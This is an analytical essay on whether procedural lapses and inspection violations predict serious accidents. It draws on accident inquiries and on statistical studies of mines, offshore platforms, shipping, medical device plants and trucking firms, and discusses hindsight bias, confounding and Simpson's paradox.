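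An overseer who checked only that the Nimrod had a signed safety case would have found no lapse, but one who read it would have found hundreds of thousands of pounds' worth of unfinished analysis, with the gaps marked. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance. The Nimrod is therefore good evidence against trusting a safety case because it has been completed, but it gives no reason to doubt the value of reading one.

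The sign-off contributed to the loss only as a missed chance to prevent it. The danger came from design changes that BAE and its predecessor made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That is plausible, because the safety case was meant to find such risks.

### Deepwater Horizon's good injury record

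The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a good injury record before a blowout in April 2010 killed 11 people and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Its injury rate measured the wrong hazards, as at the Longford gas plant, though safety writers often cite the rig to show that a good record is no protection. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) concludes that injury rates do not indicate the risk of blowouts, explosions or large spills. An overseer can therefore learn little from the rig's record about whether its crew kept up with forms and checks.

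How the crew handled a pressure test is more relevant. Engineers had plugged the well with cement and declared the job a success. They did not evaluate the cement, because they expected the pressure test to show whether the well was sealed. For the test, the drillers lowered the pressure inside the well, closed the drill pipe and watched for a rise, which would mean oil or gas was leaking in. They had trouble lowering the pressure, and after the third attempt the pressure climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch, which meant the test had clearly failed.

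The crew explained the reading away. Cullen quotes a lawyer for the national commission on the disaster, who thought the crew assumed the cement had worked, then kept testing and explaining until they had convinced themselves. The crew had therefore carried out the required check more than once, and someone auditing the rig's checklist would have seen that the test was done but not how the crew had interpreted it.

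### Why investigators nearly always find lapses

A good investigation can reconstruct a sequence of events in great detail. The NTSB used timecards, badge records, emails and text messages to narrow down when the door plug was closed to a period of about an hour and a half. Investigators can often show how one missed step led to the next, and whether managers had heard about the problem. They can do some of this even when the evidence is poor. Most of Piper Alpha sank and none of its senior managers survived, so the inquiry could give only the most likely cause of the explosion. But after 180 days of hearings, it could show in detail how people used permits.

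The same thoroughness makes it nearly certain that investigators will find some lapse, whether or not it matters. The Center for Offshore Safety, an industry group, asks its members what share of their critical maintenance, inspections and tests they complete as planned. Operators averaged 89.2% in 2021, and the lowest reported 72.4%, according to the National Academies chapter. The average operator therefore missed roughly one critical job in nine. If misses are independent, an investigator who checks 20 jobs at that operator has a 90% chance of finding at least one miss. Contractors averaged 98.4%, but an investigator who checked 200 of their jobs would still have a 96% chance of finding a miss.

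Yet the operators in the group reported only 10 incidents in the most serious category that year, although its companies worked more than 45 million hours. The figures are an imperfect count of procedural lapses, because they are self-reported and some of the late jobs may have left equipment in a dangerous state. They do suggest that missed inspections are common offshore, even at companies that have no major accidents.

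Unequal scrutiny can also create a correlation where none exists. Before the accident, the final check on the paperwork for the rivet repair was only for signatures. Afterwards, the NTSB took statements from dozens of people and searched every available record. Suppose 60% of organizations have a certain lapse, whether or not they go on to fail. Investigators find every case among the organizations that failed, so they record the lapse at 60% of them. Routine inspectors, who have much less time, notice a quarter of the cases among the others, so they record it at 15%. A researcher who compared the two sets of records would calculate a likelihood ratio of 4, even though the lapse predicts nothing.

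### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. It affects accident reports because investigators start from the accident and work backwards, following only the problems that led to it.

The sixteen compliance cases over Boeing's parts-removal rules stand out after an accident involving a missing removal record, but FAA inspectors were working before it happened. In the year to September 2023, they recorded 68 alleged breaches at the Renton factory and cited the instruction on removals in none of them. The NTSB reasonably criticizes the agency's record-keeping for this, since its system could not bring up a ten-year-old problem. But even a better database would have given inspectors only a list of recurring problems, without showing which of them would lead to a plane losing part of its fuselage.

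Hindsight also makes accidents seem more certain than they were. Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod fire "inevitable", though he also notes that the people responsible for the plane thought it safe because it had flown for 30 years. They were wrong to rely on that record alone, but a hazard that destroys one plane after a whole fleet has flown for decades is better described as a small risk repeated many times. An overseer in 2005 could have called the risk unacceptable without being able to predict a fire in 2006.

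Investigators can disagree about whether a lapse took place. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, NASA managers had repeatedly waived a launch constraint on the booster seals. The presidential commission saw rule-breaking at NASA, while Vaughan saw compliance. Waivers were part of the agency's procedure, so managers at the time saw them as completed paperwork, but someone who knows that the seals failed will naturally see a waiver as a skipped safeguard. A researcher coding old accidents could therefore record Challenger as involving a lapse or not.

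### The half of the table that investigations leave empty

Investigators rarely examine organizations that have not failed, because investigations usually start after an accident. If they did, chance findings and hindsight would matter less. Choosing cases by the result one hopes to explain is called selection on the outcome, and here it leaves out data on how often lapses occur in organizations that have not failed.

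| | Had a serious failure | Did not have one |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse beforehand | Door plug, Piper Alpha, Upper Big Branch | Unknown |
| No lapse on the record examined | Nimrod (judging by its sign-offs), Challenger (on Vaughan's account) | Unknown |

The table omits Deepwater Horizon because its injury record isn't enough to place it in either row. The entries in the left-hand column can't be used to calculate a percentage, because safety writers retell accidents that make good lessons, which favors those with warning signs. A proper sample would include every serious failure in an industry over some period, not just the famous ones.

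In the hypothetical industry of 1,000 operators, 12 of the 20 that failed had a lapse beforehand. Even if investigators established this beyond doubt, we would still need to know how many of the 980 operators that didn't fail also had lapses before we could tell whether lapses predict failure.

| Safe operators that also had a lapse | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an operator with a lapse fails |
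|---|---|---|
| 588 of 980 (60%) | 1 | 2.0% |
| 294 of 980 (30%) | 2 | 3.9% |
| 49 of 980 (5%) | 12 | 19.7% |

In the top row, a lapse does not help predict failure, because the 2% failure rate is the same as for the whole industry. In the bottom row, a lapse raises the risk almost tenfold. The 20 investigation reports would be identical in both cases.

In a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, Cullen said he was struck by how frequently signs of danger had come before major accidents. He illustrated the point with eight disasters, all of which had such signs. Examples chosen from disasters can't show how often the same signs appear without a disaster, but the speech does mention some of those cases. Other ferries in the same fleet as the Herald of Free Enterprise had sailed with their bow doors open before it capsized in 1987. London Underground had had fires before the one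 at King's Cross station that year, and its directors had come to regard fires as an occupational hazard.

Comparing one disaster with another doesn't help either, because it doesn't show whether organizations that stayed safe had the same problems. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) lists 12 "uncanny" parallels between the loss of the Nimrod and that of the space shuttle Columbia, including staff cuts, constant reorganization and a "can do" attitude. Many large public bodies probably have several of these features.

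The NTSB's investigation has a smaller version of the same gap. The board found several errors in the few work records that covered the area around the door plug, and worried that they were signs of wider problems in Boeing's factory. That may well be right, but if the records for most other planes on the line had similar errors, no one could have used such errors to predict which plane would lose a panel. Inspectors might still have been able to use them to identify a factory that was more likely than others to build such a plane, but testing that would require comparable records from other factories.

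Someone could have made the comparison for Piper Alpha by examining permits on a sample of other North Sea installations as closely as the inquiry examined Piper Alpha's, then following those platforms for several years. Frank Dobson, the opposition's spokesman, put the number of North Sea installations at 217 during the 1990 debate in Parliament. Wakeham agreed in the same debate, according to Hansard, that the disaster was "not symptomatic of a badly run industry". The missing signatures would have given an inspector reason to single out Piper Alpha before the fire only if the other operators filled in their permits more carefully.

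## Do violations found by inspectors predict later accidents?

Accident investigators rarely look at organizations that stayed safe, but inspectors visit them routinely, so researchers can use inspection records to test whether operators with more violations later have more accidents. They have done this for mines, oil platforms, ships and medical device factories. They have often found a link, but it is usually small, and in several cases it shrank or changed direction once they accounted for the operator's size or looked at the following year.

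US mines have unusually detailed records of inspections and injuries. The federal mine regulator, MSHA, has to inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. Mines also have to report their injuries and the hours their employees work, so researchers can compare injury rates at large and small mines.

### Violations and injuries in the same year

*Poor adherence to dust, noise and safety regulations predict injury rates* (Friedman, Shannon and colleagues, 2023) analyses MSHA's records of underground coal mines from 2000 to 2019. For every ten additional "significant and substantial" violations in a year, a mine's injury rate was 2.0% higher on average. MSHA uses that label for hazards reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness, so some connection with injuries is expected. But the connection is weak, since a mine with 50 more of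 these violations than another would have an injury rate only about 10% higher.

Each violation of rescue or recovery procedures was associated with a 1.8% higher injury rate, nearly the increase associated with ten significant and substantial violations. Rescue procedures matter mostly after something has gone wrong, so violating them probably caused few of the injuries. If the link is real, it probably comes from a common cause, such as managers who neglect both rescue planning and everyday hazards. Overseers hope that procedural lapses will reveal this kind of underlying problem.

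The figure for safety committees was larger than either of these. Mines with a committee had injury rates 14.5% lower than those without, a difference that would correspond to roughly 80 significant and substantial violations. The committees may not be the cause, since careful managers may be more willing to have one. Still, an overseer might learn more by asking whether a mine has a committee than by counting a few extra violations.

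The violations that Friedman and colleagues counted probably did not come before the injuries, although the paper's title uses the word "predict". The researchers added up violations and injuries by calendar year, and their abstract mentions no lag between the two. An injury can also lead to a citation. If a conveyor crushes a miner's hand in March, MSHA may investigate in April and cite the mine for an unguarded conveyor. Both events are then counted in the same year, and the violation looks like a warning of the injury.

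The study's results on deaths show how much timing matters. In a year when a miner died, the mine's injury rate was 11.9% higher than otherwise, but in the following year it was 10.4% lower, perhaps because managers and inspectors had reacted to the death. Violations could likewise be associated with higher injury rates in the same year and lower ones in the next.

### Larger mines have more of everything

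A mine with more workers has more injuries, violations and deaths, even if each worker is just as safe as at a small mine. The number of workers is a confounder, a factor that affects both the signal and the outcome. Exposure, such as hours worked, is probably the most common confounder in safety research.

Suppose that at every mine in a country, 2 in 100 workers have a reportable injury each year and 2 in 10,000 die. A mine with 10 workers would average one injury every five years and have a 0.2% chance of a death in any one year. A mine with 500 workers would average ten injuries a year and have a nearly 10% chance of at least one death. A researcher who ignored size would find that the mine with more injuries was almost 50 times as likely to have a death, even though the risk to each worker is the same at both mines.

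In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) measured how much the link between injuries and later deaths depends on hours worked. They followed 27,466 US mines from 2000 to 2012 and compared each mine's injuries in one year with its deaths in the next. They counted 668 fatal events, treating a disaster that killed several people as a single event. Before they controlled for hours worked, each additional reportable injury, meaning one that needed medical treatment but no time off, multiplied the odds of a fatal event in the next year by 1.19. After they controlled for hours, the figure was 1.01, too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. For a mine with ten extra injuries, controlling for hours reduces the implied increase in odds from nearly sixfold to about 10%.

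The same five researchers repeated the analysis in *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), using data on 24,910 mines and 413 fatal events from 2006 to 2017. The table gives the factor by which each additional event multiplied the odds of a fatal event a year later.

| Event in the previous year | Moore and colleagues, hours ignored | Moore and colleagues, hours controlled | Yorio and colleagues, hours controlled |
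|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | Not significant |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Disabling injuries lost most of their apparent predictive power in the first study and all of their statistical significance in the second. The two studies share seven years of data, but their results differ on which injuries are predictive. One reason may be that Moore and colleagues apparently put all four counts into their adjusted model together, while the later study tested them one at a time. If so, hours worked may not explain the whole drop from 1.19 to 1.01. Either way, the exact figures depend on choices on which reasonable researchers could differ.

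Moore and colleagues warn that controlling for hours could hide a real effect, because hours influence both minor injuries and deaths. They suggest treating the unadjusted figure as an upper limit and the adjusted one as a lower limit. The adjusted figure is more relevant to an overseer such as MSHA, which already knows how many hours each mine works and needs to know how much minor injuries improve the prediction.

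The total number of days that injured workers lost was more informative. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 17.34 times the odds of a fatal event in the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Controlling for hours reduced this odds ratio to 2.69, which is still a useful difference. But for mines that lost between 1 and 16 days, the same adjustment reduced it from 2.55 to 0.95. Fatal events were also so rare that even a mine with nearly three times the usual odds would very probably have none that year.

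Near misses were still weakly linked to deaths in both studies, which is harder to explain. Mines have to report certain dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, and 73% of those in the first study were roof falls. But roof falls caused only 9% of the deaths, while vehicles, conveyors and other powered haulage caused 29% and machinery 19%. If near misses and deaths mostly involve different hazards, we would expect no link between them under Hopkins's argument. Weak management may contribute to both. But roofs fall mainly in underground mines, and nearly half of the mines in the second study were sand and gravel operations. Neither study's model controlled for the type of mine, so the mines with more near misses may simply have been the underground ones, which could be deadlier for other reasons.

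Moore and colleagues also go further than their evidence allows. They expect efforts that reduce minor incidents to reduce deaths too, whether or not the two share a cause. They suggest that such efforts may improve a mine's whole safety culture, but if a better culture reduced both, then culture would be a shared cause.

### What happened after a citation

Both of those studies counted injuries and near misses, not broken rules. *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety* (Yorio, Willmer and Haight, 2014) compared the citations inspectors issued in one year with the injuries mines reported in the next. It covered more than 13,000 mines in each of two periods and controlled for the number of employees, average hours per employee and the previous year's injuries.

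They also sorted the citations by what the mine had failed to do. Some mines had not written a required plan, such as one for ventilation or training. Others had not done a required check, such as sampling the air for dust or inspecting a drilling area before work began. A few had not investigated an accident or followed up on hearing loss. These failures are close to procedural lapses. Most citations were for physical conditions, such as a moving machine part without a guard.

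| Type of citation | Change in next year's injuries per citation, 2003–2005 | Change per citation, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | −1.5% | −0.2% |
| Significant and substantial | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| High negligence or reckless disregard | −1.0% | −0.3% |
| Missing or inadequate plan | −4.5% | −4.8% |
| Missed check | −4.4% | −5.8% |
| No investigation or follow-up | −18.5% | −10.1% |

Every type of citation preceded a fall in injuries, and the largest falls followed citations for missed procedures. If procedural lapses warned of injuries, these figures should be positive. Friedman and colleagues, by contrast, found more injuries where there were more significant and substantial violations. They studied only underground coal mines, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the change of sign fits their finding about the year after a death.

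The obvious explanation is that inspectors make mines fix what they find. If an inspector finds a dead gas alarm and the mine replaces it, the record may show a violation and no accident, even though the fault might have led to an explosion if nobody had noticed it. Inspection records can therefore understate how well uncorrected violations would predict accidents, and if inspectors got every dangerous fault they found fixed, the recorded violations could fail to predict accidents at all.

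Yorio, Willmer and Haight suggest that citations for poor planning and checking also teach managers how to prevent accidents, whereas a citation for an unguarded machine only gets the guard put back. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit their data. They gave each mine and each owner its own baseline level of injuries in their model, which would absorb much of any lasting difference between badly run and well-run mines, the difference a common cause would produce. The large effect for failures to investigate is also based on few citations, about one a year for every 50 mines.

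Another problem is that mines report their own injuries. A mine that does not investigate its accidents may not report all of them either. Negligent mines would then seem to have fewer injuries than they do, and violations would look like a sign of safety. Deaths are much harder to hide, but they are too rare for most studies of violations to use.

Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden (2011), in *Preliminary Empirical Assessment of Offshore Production Platforms in the Gulf of Mexico*, examined 3,020 oil platforms between 1996 and 2010. They found that noncompliance persisted, with little evidence that enforcement deterred later violations. The common-cause theory depends on this persistence, because violations can reveal a lasting weakness only if the same platforms keep having them. Repeated visits by one strict inspector are unlikely to explain the pattern, since the regulator's lead inspectors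 avoided sending the same person to a platform two years running.

It is difficult to tell from ordinary records whether harsher enforcement prevents accidents, because regulators are harshest where they expect trouble. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, used the weather to get around this problem. Inspectors fly to offshore platforms by helicopter. When high winds close part of a district, the inspectors due to go there join colleagues visiting platforms in the calmer part. Some platforms therefore get an extra inspector because of wind many miles away, not because anyone suspects they are dangerous.

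An extra inspector led to about 0.25 more orders per inspection to shut down a whole platform, compared with an average of 0.034. Over the next 12 months, platforms that had received the extra inspector reported an estimated 0.12 fewer spills, fires, injuries and other incidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average platform had only 0.109 incidents in that time, so a reduction of 0.12 can't be taken literally. The margin of error included both a substantial benefit and no benefit. With 2,008 inspections, the study was too small to show whether harsher sanctions prevent accidents.

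### Deficiencies and detentions at sea

The strongest link between violations and later disasters is in shipping. Countries send inspectors aboard foreign ships in their ports, a system called port state control. The inspectors list a ship's deficiencies and can detain the ship until its owner corrects the serious ones.

Heij and Knapp (2018), in *Predictive power of inspection outcomes for future shipping accidents*, combined eight kinds of deficiencies, including those in crew qualifications, fatigue, certificates and machinery, into a single score for each ship. Compared with ships that had below-average scores, those with above-average scores were about six times as likely to be lost completely, about twice as likely to have a very serious accident, 1.5 times as likely to have a serious one and 1.3 times as likely to have a less serious one.

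The timing is better than in the coal-mine study. Heij and Knapp counted only deficiencies from inspections in the 365 days before an accident, so the accident could not have caused them. Their data included 376,508 yearly records of ships, 23,676 accidents and 436,852 deficiencies.

Even with a sixfold difference in risk, most ships with bad scores stay afloat. About 0.16% of recently inspected ships were lost each year. If half of them had above-average scores, a factor of six would mean annual losses of about 0.27% in that half and 0.05% in the other. An insurer could use that difference to set premiums, but a port official who predicted that a ship with a bad score would sink within a year would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

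Oddly, the link is strongest for the worst accidents. Badly run ships may be worse at stopping a small fire from spreading, since the deficiencies included faulty alarms and life-saving equipment. Underreporting may also explain some of the pattern. Owners can hide a minor collision but not a missing ship, and Heij and Knapp note that the data on total losses are much more complete. If careless owners hide more of their minor accidents, the link with those accidents will look weaker than it is.

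The score also does not show which deficiencies matter. Ships with one kind of deficiency tended to have others, so Heij and Knapp expected the effects of different deficiencies to be hard to separate. For example, an expired certificate may have no predictive value of its own and may just be more common on ships with corroded hulls.

A year later, the same researchers published *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2019), which seems to contradict this. For each of 71,655 ships, they estimated the probability that inspectors would detain it and the probability that it would have a serious or very serious incident. They based the estimates on past records and on facts such as the ship's type, age, size and owner. When they ranked the ships by each probability, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.002, or practically zero.

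They then looked at which ships had serious incidents between January and March 2018. Of the fifth of ships with the highest risk of detention, 0.21% had one, compared with 0.26% of the fifth with the lowest risk. The estimates of incident risk did better, with 0.33% in the highest fifth and 0.14% in the lowest. Only 173 ships had a serious incident in those three months, so the slightly lower rate among ships with a high risk of detention, about 30 ships against 37, could easily be chance. But there was no sign that a high risk of detention meant a high risk of accidents.

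Several things could reconcile the two results. Inspectors tended to detain older and smaller ships, while newer and larger ships had more serious incidents. Larger ships may spend more time at sea, in which case their greater exposure would hide a link between detentions and incidents rather than create one. A detention, like a citation at a mine, also requires the owner to make repairs, in this case before the ship can leave. And detention is a cruder measure than a score, because it doesn't distinguish a ship with one serious fault from a ship with 30, or a ship that narrowly avoids detention from one in perfect order.

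Inspectors also detain few of the ships that have serious incidents. Knapp and van de Velden (2024), in *Predicting inspection outcomes and evaluating port state control targeting using random forests*, found that only 2.5% of the ships that had serious or very serious incidents in 2020 and 2021 had been detained, and more than 70% had not been inspected at all. In 2017, according to Heij and Knapp, there were 2.8 detentions for every 100 ships in the world fleet. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but it suggests that detention was about as common among ships that had serious incidents as among ships in general, which would put its likelihood ratio close to 1.

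Heij and Knapp found that past serious incidents raised a ship's estimated risk of another, while past detentions added nothing to the estimate once they had accounted for other factors. They calculated that port authorities could find 30% to 50% more of the ships about to have serious incidents if they considered incident risk as well as detention risk. This agrees with Hopkins's advice to measure events as close to the accident as the data allow.

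### Medical devices and returning inspectors

In medicine, the failure is usually a faulty product. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared the results of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections with later recalls of medical devices. It covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006. Plants that did badly in an inspection were generally more likely to have a recall afterwards.

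Results from an investigator's first visit to a plant were "highly predictive" of recalls, but results from repeat visits by the same person were much less so, Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma in *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). He blamed complacency. The plants' products also seemed to get worse. After an investigator's third audit of a firm, the risk of a recall was 57% higher, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*.

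INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports the researchers' estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total. The estimate assumes that investigators' familiarity with a plant causes the extra recalls. But the FDA did not assign investigators at random, and an investigator might return to a plant because it has had problems. The finding that familiar investigators' reports predict recalls less well is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on what caused the recalls.

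Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety. Ball prefers them to counts of violations because they are "hard to manipulate", as he told Today's Medical Developments. A fall in violations may mean either a better plant or a less attentive inspector. But recalls depend on whether a company notices a defect and admits it, and a conscientious manufacturer may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the market. If conscientious manufacturers also do well in inspections, the true connection between bad inspections and bad products could be stronger than the link Ball and colleagues found.

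The oil platforms are a second case in which inspectors' familiarity with a site may have affected enforcement. In 2003 the offshore regulator closed its inspections office in Corpus Christi, Texas, and inspectors from Lake Jackson took over its platforms. Muehlenbachs and Cohen, in *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement*, found that the new inspectors imposed harsher sanctions. The researchers suspect that long acquaintance had made the old inspectors lenient, since inspectors who know a platform well should be better at finding its faults. Some inspectors said that platform staff pleaded with them, making remarks such as "there goes my bonus".

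### How inspectors affect the count

A violation gets into the records only if an inspector visits, notices it and decides to write it down, so two equally careless operators can have very different records. The weather study by Muehlenbachs and colleagues shows how strongly the number of recorded violations depends on the size of the inspection team.

| Inspectors on the visit | Visits that shut down equipment | Visits that shut down the platform | Platforms with an incident in the next 12 months |
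|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19.6% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Two | 25.0% | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| Three | 33.7% | 10.1% | 14.6% |

Larger inspection teams imposed more sanctions, and the platforms they visited had more incidents afterward. The regulator probably sent larger teams to platforms it already considered risky. Larger teams also shut down more platforms when their size was due to the wind rather than to perceived risk. Part of the link between sanctions and later incidents may therefore reflect what the regulator knew before the inspection, in which case it would learn little new from the sanctions.

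A lone inspector has to review the paperwork and test the safety devices one after the other, whereas in a team one person reads the records while the others do the tests. If lone inspectors run short of time, the mix of violations they find will depend on which job they rush. Operators also usually know when to expect a visit, since the regulator announced 99.9% of its inspections in advance so that the helicopter could land. They can update their logs before an announced visit far more easily than they can replace a corroded pipe.

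The frequency of visits has a similar effect. Suppose an inspector has a 25% chance of noticing a missing record on any one visit. A surface mine with two inspections a year has a 44% chance of a citation, and an underground mine with four has a 68% chance. The underground mine will look more careless, even if both mines are missing the same record. If underground mines also have more deaths, the citations will seem to predict the deaths.

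Enforcement also changes over time. After several mine disasters in 2006, Congress passed a new mine-safety law. In the data of Yorio, Willmer and Haight, the average mine received 11 citations a year in the earlier period and over 14 in the later one, and its average yearly penalties rose from about $2,250 to $10,700. Meanwhile, injuries fell from 0.81 to 0.67 per mine. The extra citations reflect changes in MSHA's enforcement more than changes in the mines. Enforcement may also have become stricter in shipping, where detentions rose by about 70% in five years while the number of inspections stayed flat, according to The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*. But ships may instead be in worse condition, and the totals can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

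Inspectors in different places also apply different standards. Knapp and van de Velden found that about half of ship inspections worldwide turned up no deficiencies, but that the share varied widely between the regional groups of countries that run the inspections. A ship that trades in a strict region will build up a worse record than an identical ship elsewhere. Heij and Knapp tried to reduce this problem in their 2018 study by combining data from five regional groups and leaving out follow-up inspections.

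In that study, even having been inspected was associated with accidents. Of the ships inspected in the previous year, 8.0% had an accident of some kind, compared with 3.0% of the others. Heij and Knapp took this as evidence that port authorities are good at choosing risky ships, but a ship that calls at many ports also has more chances both to be inspected and to hit something. Total losses were slightly less common among inspected ships, at 0.16% a year compared with 0.19% for the rest. If inspectors had mainly been picking out the least seaworthy ships, total losses should have been more common among the ships they inspected, unless the inspections prevented some.

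Some hazards raise the number of accidents without raising the number of violations. Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden found that each additional 100 feet of water raised the probability of an incident on a typical platform in the Gulf of Mexico by 8.5%. Yet inspectors found slightly fewer violations on deepwater platforms. Comparing all platforms while ignoring depth would make violations look less dangerous than they are, or even protective. Good studies compare similar workplaces, for example platforms of similar depth and output that are inspected equally often by teams of the same size. They still can't adjust for hazards that nobody measured.

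The incidents that companies report can be as misleading as the violations that inspectors find. BP was more likely than most other large producers in the Gulf to report an incident, but less likely to be sanctioned during an inspection. Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden could not tell whether BP was reporting its incidents more dutifully or inspectors were treating it leniently. These figures are not clear evidence of a missed warning before the 2010 blowout at BP's well, which the Deepwater Horizon was drilling. The study covered fixed production platforms, not mobile drilling rigs, and a regulator looking at the same figures in 2009 could have accepted either explanation.

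## When paperwork faults are separated from dangerous conduct

Heij and Knapp could not tell whether an expired certificate helps to predict shipwrecks or is just more common on ships with corroded hulls. US truck inspections offer better evidence, because the regulator scores different types of violation separately. Trucking firms with bad scores for dangerous driving or poor maintenance later crash more than average. Firms with bad scores in the category closest to paperwork crash slightly less than average, although that result depends on which firms researchers compare them with.

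### How the regulator scores trucking firms

Inspectors, usually state or local police, check trucks and buses for up to 899 violations, according to the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a review by an expert panel. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sorts the violations into six scored categories: unsafe driving, driving hours, vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and "Driver Fitness". A seventh score covers past crashes.

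Driver Fitness, which covers licences, medical qualifications, training and experience, is the category closest to paperwork. But it includes both drivers with expired medical certificates, who may be perfectly healthy, and drivers who have never learned to handle a heavy truck, who are dangerous. The driving-hours category is even more mixed, because it combines badly completed logs with driving for too long.

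To score a firm in a category, FMCSA gives each of its violations from the past two years a severity weight from 1 to 10. Reckless driving has a weight of 10 and illegal parking a weight of 1, according to *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress. Recent violations count for more. FMCSA adds up the weighted violations and divides by the number of relevant inspections, so that a firm does not look worse just because inspectors stop its trucks more often. For example, a firm with two violations weighted 6 and 4 in five equally recent inspections would have a rate of 10 ÷ 5, or 2. For unsafe driving and past crashes, the agency instead divides by the number of vehicles, adjusted for mileage.

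FMCSA then ranks the firm against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes, and converts the rank to a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is worst. A firm whose score passes a fixed threshold, such as 65 for unsafe driving at most firms, gets an "alert" and may then receive a warning letter or a visit from investigators.

### Crashes by type of violation

FMCSA tested the system by scoring firms on data from 2009 and 2010, then counting their crashes from January 2011 to June 2012. Firms with no alerts had 2.69 crashes per 100 vehicles. The rate rose to 4.26 for firms with one alert, 5.77 with two, 6.24 with three or four, and 7.17 with five or more. Part of this rise comes from the score for past crashes, since a firm can get an alert just for having crashed often.

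The results for each category are more useful here. The last column shows the number of vehicles at flagged firms divided by the number of firms.

| Firms with an alert for | Crashes per 100 vehicles | Difference from the average of 3.43 | Vehicles per flagged firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | 6.62 | +93% | 20 |
| Past crashes | 6.34 | +85% | 53 |
| Driving hours | 6.26 | +83% | 15 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 5.65 | +65% | 15 |
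| Drugs and alcohol | 4.61 | +34% | 15 |
| Hazardous materials | 4.49 | +31% | 336 |
| Driver Fitness | 3.11 | −9% | 64 |

Other researchers got similar results for Driver Fitness. GAO repeated the analysis with its own selection of firms and found 2.9 crashes per 100 vehicles at firms above the Driver Fitness threshold, compared with 3.9 at scored firms below it. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) found that firms with a Driver Fitness alert had 0.87 times the crash rate of firms without one, while firms with an unsafe driving alert had 1.74 times the rate of firms without that alert. ATRI criticized the agency for giving too much weight to "safety-irrelevant violations", according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *New Research Points to CSA Shortcomings, Reforms* (2012).

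ATRI is the research arm of the American Trucking Associations, whose members would benefit if the regulator stopped counting such violations. ATRI also compared scores with crashes from the same period, so its figures do not show whether scores predict later crashes. GAO has no stake in the outcome and used later crashes, which makes its matching result more persuasive.

Violations that involve dangerous conduct predict crashes much better, even for individual drivers. Overdrive's *Here are the citations ATRI says most closely correlate with crash risk* reports that, in an ATRI study of more than 435,000 truck drivers, those cited for reckless driving or failing to yield had twice the crash risk of those who weren't. Drivers with a previous crash had a 74% higher risk. Failing to yield can directly cause a collision, so its link to crashes can be explained without a theory about management.

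The Driver Fitness result looks less clear when flagged firms are compared with firms that had no alerts. Paul Green and Daniel Blower, who evaluated the scoring system for FMCSA, made that comparison and found that flagged firms had 1.46 times the crash rate. FMCSA's own figures also show a higher rate for flagged firms, at 3.11 compared with 2.69 for firms without alerts. The industry average is above 3.11 because it includes firms flagged for speeding and tired drivers.

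This doesn't show that missing certificates predict crashes, because a firm with a Driver Fitness alert may also have one for unsafe driving. A cleaner test would compare firms whose only alert was for Driver Fitness with similar firms with no alerts.

Firm size also affects the comparison. The average firm with a Driver Fitness alert had 64 vehicles, while the average firm with a driving-hours alert had 15. Among flagged firms, those with five vehicles or fewer had 7.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, and those with more than 500 had 3.72. Driver Fitness alerts may therefore look harmless partly because they go to larger firms. But hazardous-materials alerts went to much larger firms, which still crashed more than average, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

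### How a link can change direction

The link changed from negative to positive when FMCSA later looked only at firms that carry other people's goods in trucks with trailers, many of which drive long distances. In that group, firms with a Driver Fitness alert had 7.21 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with an average of 5.20 for all firms that mainly run trucks with trailers.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen when flagged firms do a different mix of work from other firms. In this invented example, long-haul trucks crash more than local ones, and most flagged trucks are local:

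| | Flagged firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haul trucks | 12 crashes among 200 trucks (6%) | 25 among 500 (5%) |
| Local trucks | 10 among 800 (1.25%) | 5 among 500 (1%) |
| All trucks | 22 among 1,000 (2.2%) | 30 among 1,000 (3%) |

The flagged firms crash more in both kinds of work, but they look safer overall because they do less of the dangerous kind. FMCSA argued similarly for looking at the subgroup, which leaves out firms that make many short trips. Such trips seldom end in a serious crash.

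The two rates still aren't directly comparable, because the 7.21 covers only firms that haul for hire, while the 5.20 also covers companies that carry their own goods. If for-hire firms generally crash more, that explains some of the gap. The crash rate in this subgroup was above 5.20 for all seven types of alert, as we would expect in that case. But firms with a Driver Fitness alert crashed slightly more than those with a maintenance alert (6.97), and maintenance is one of the better predictors in the industry as a whole.

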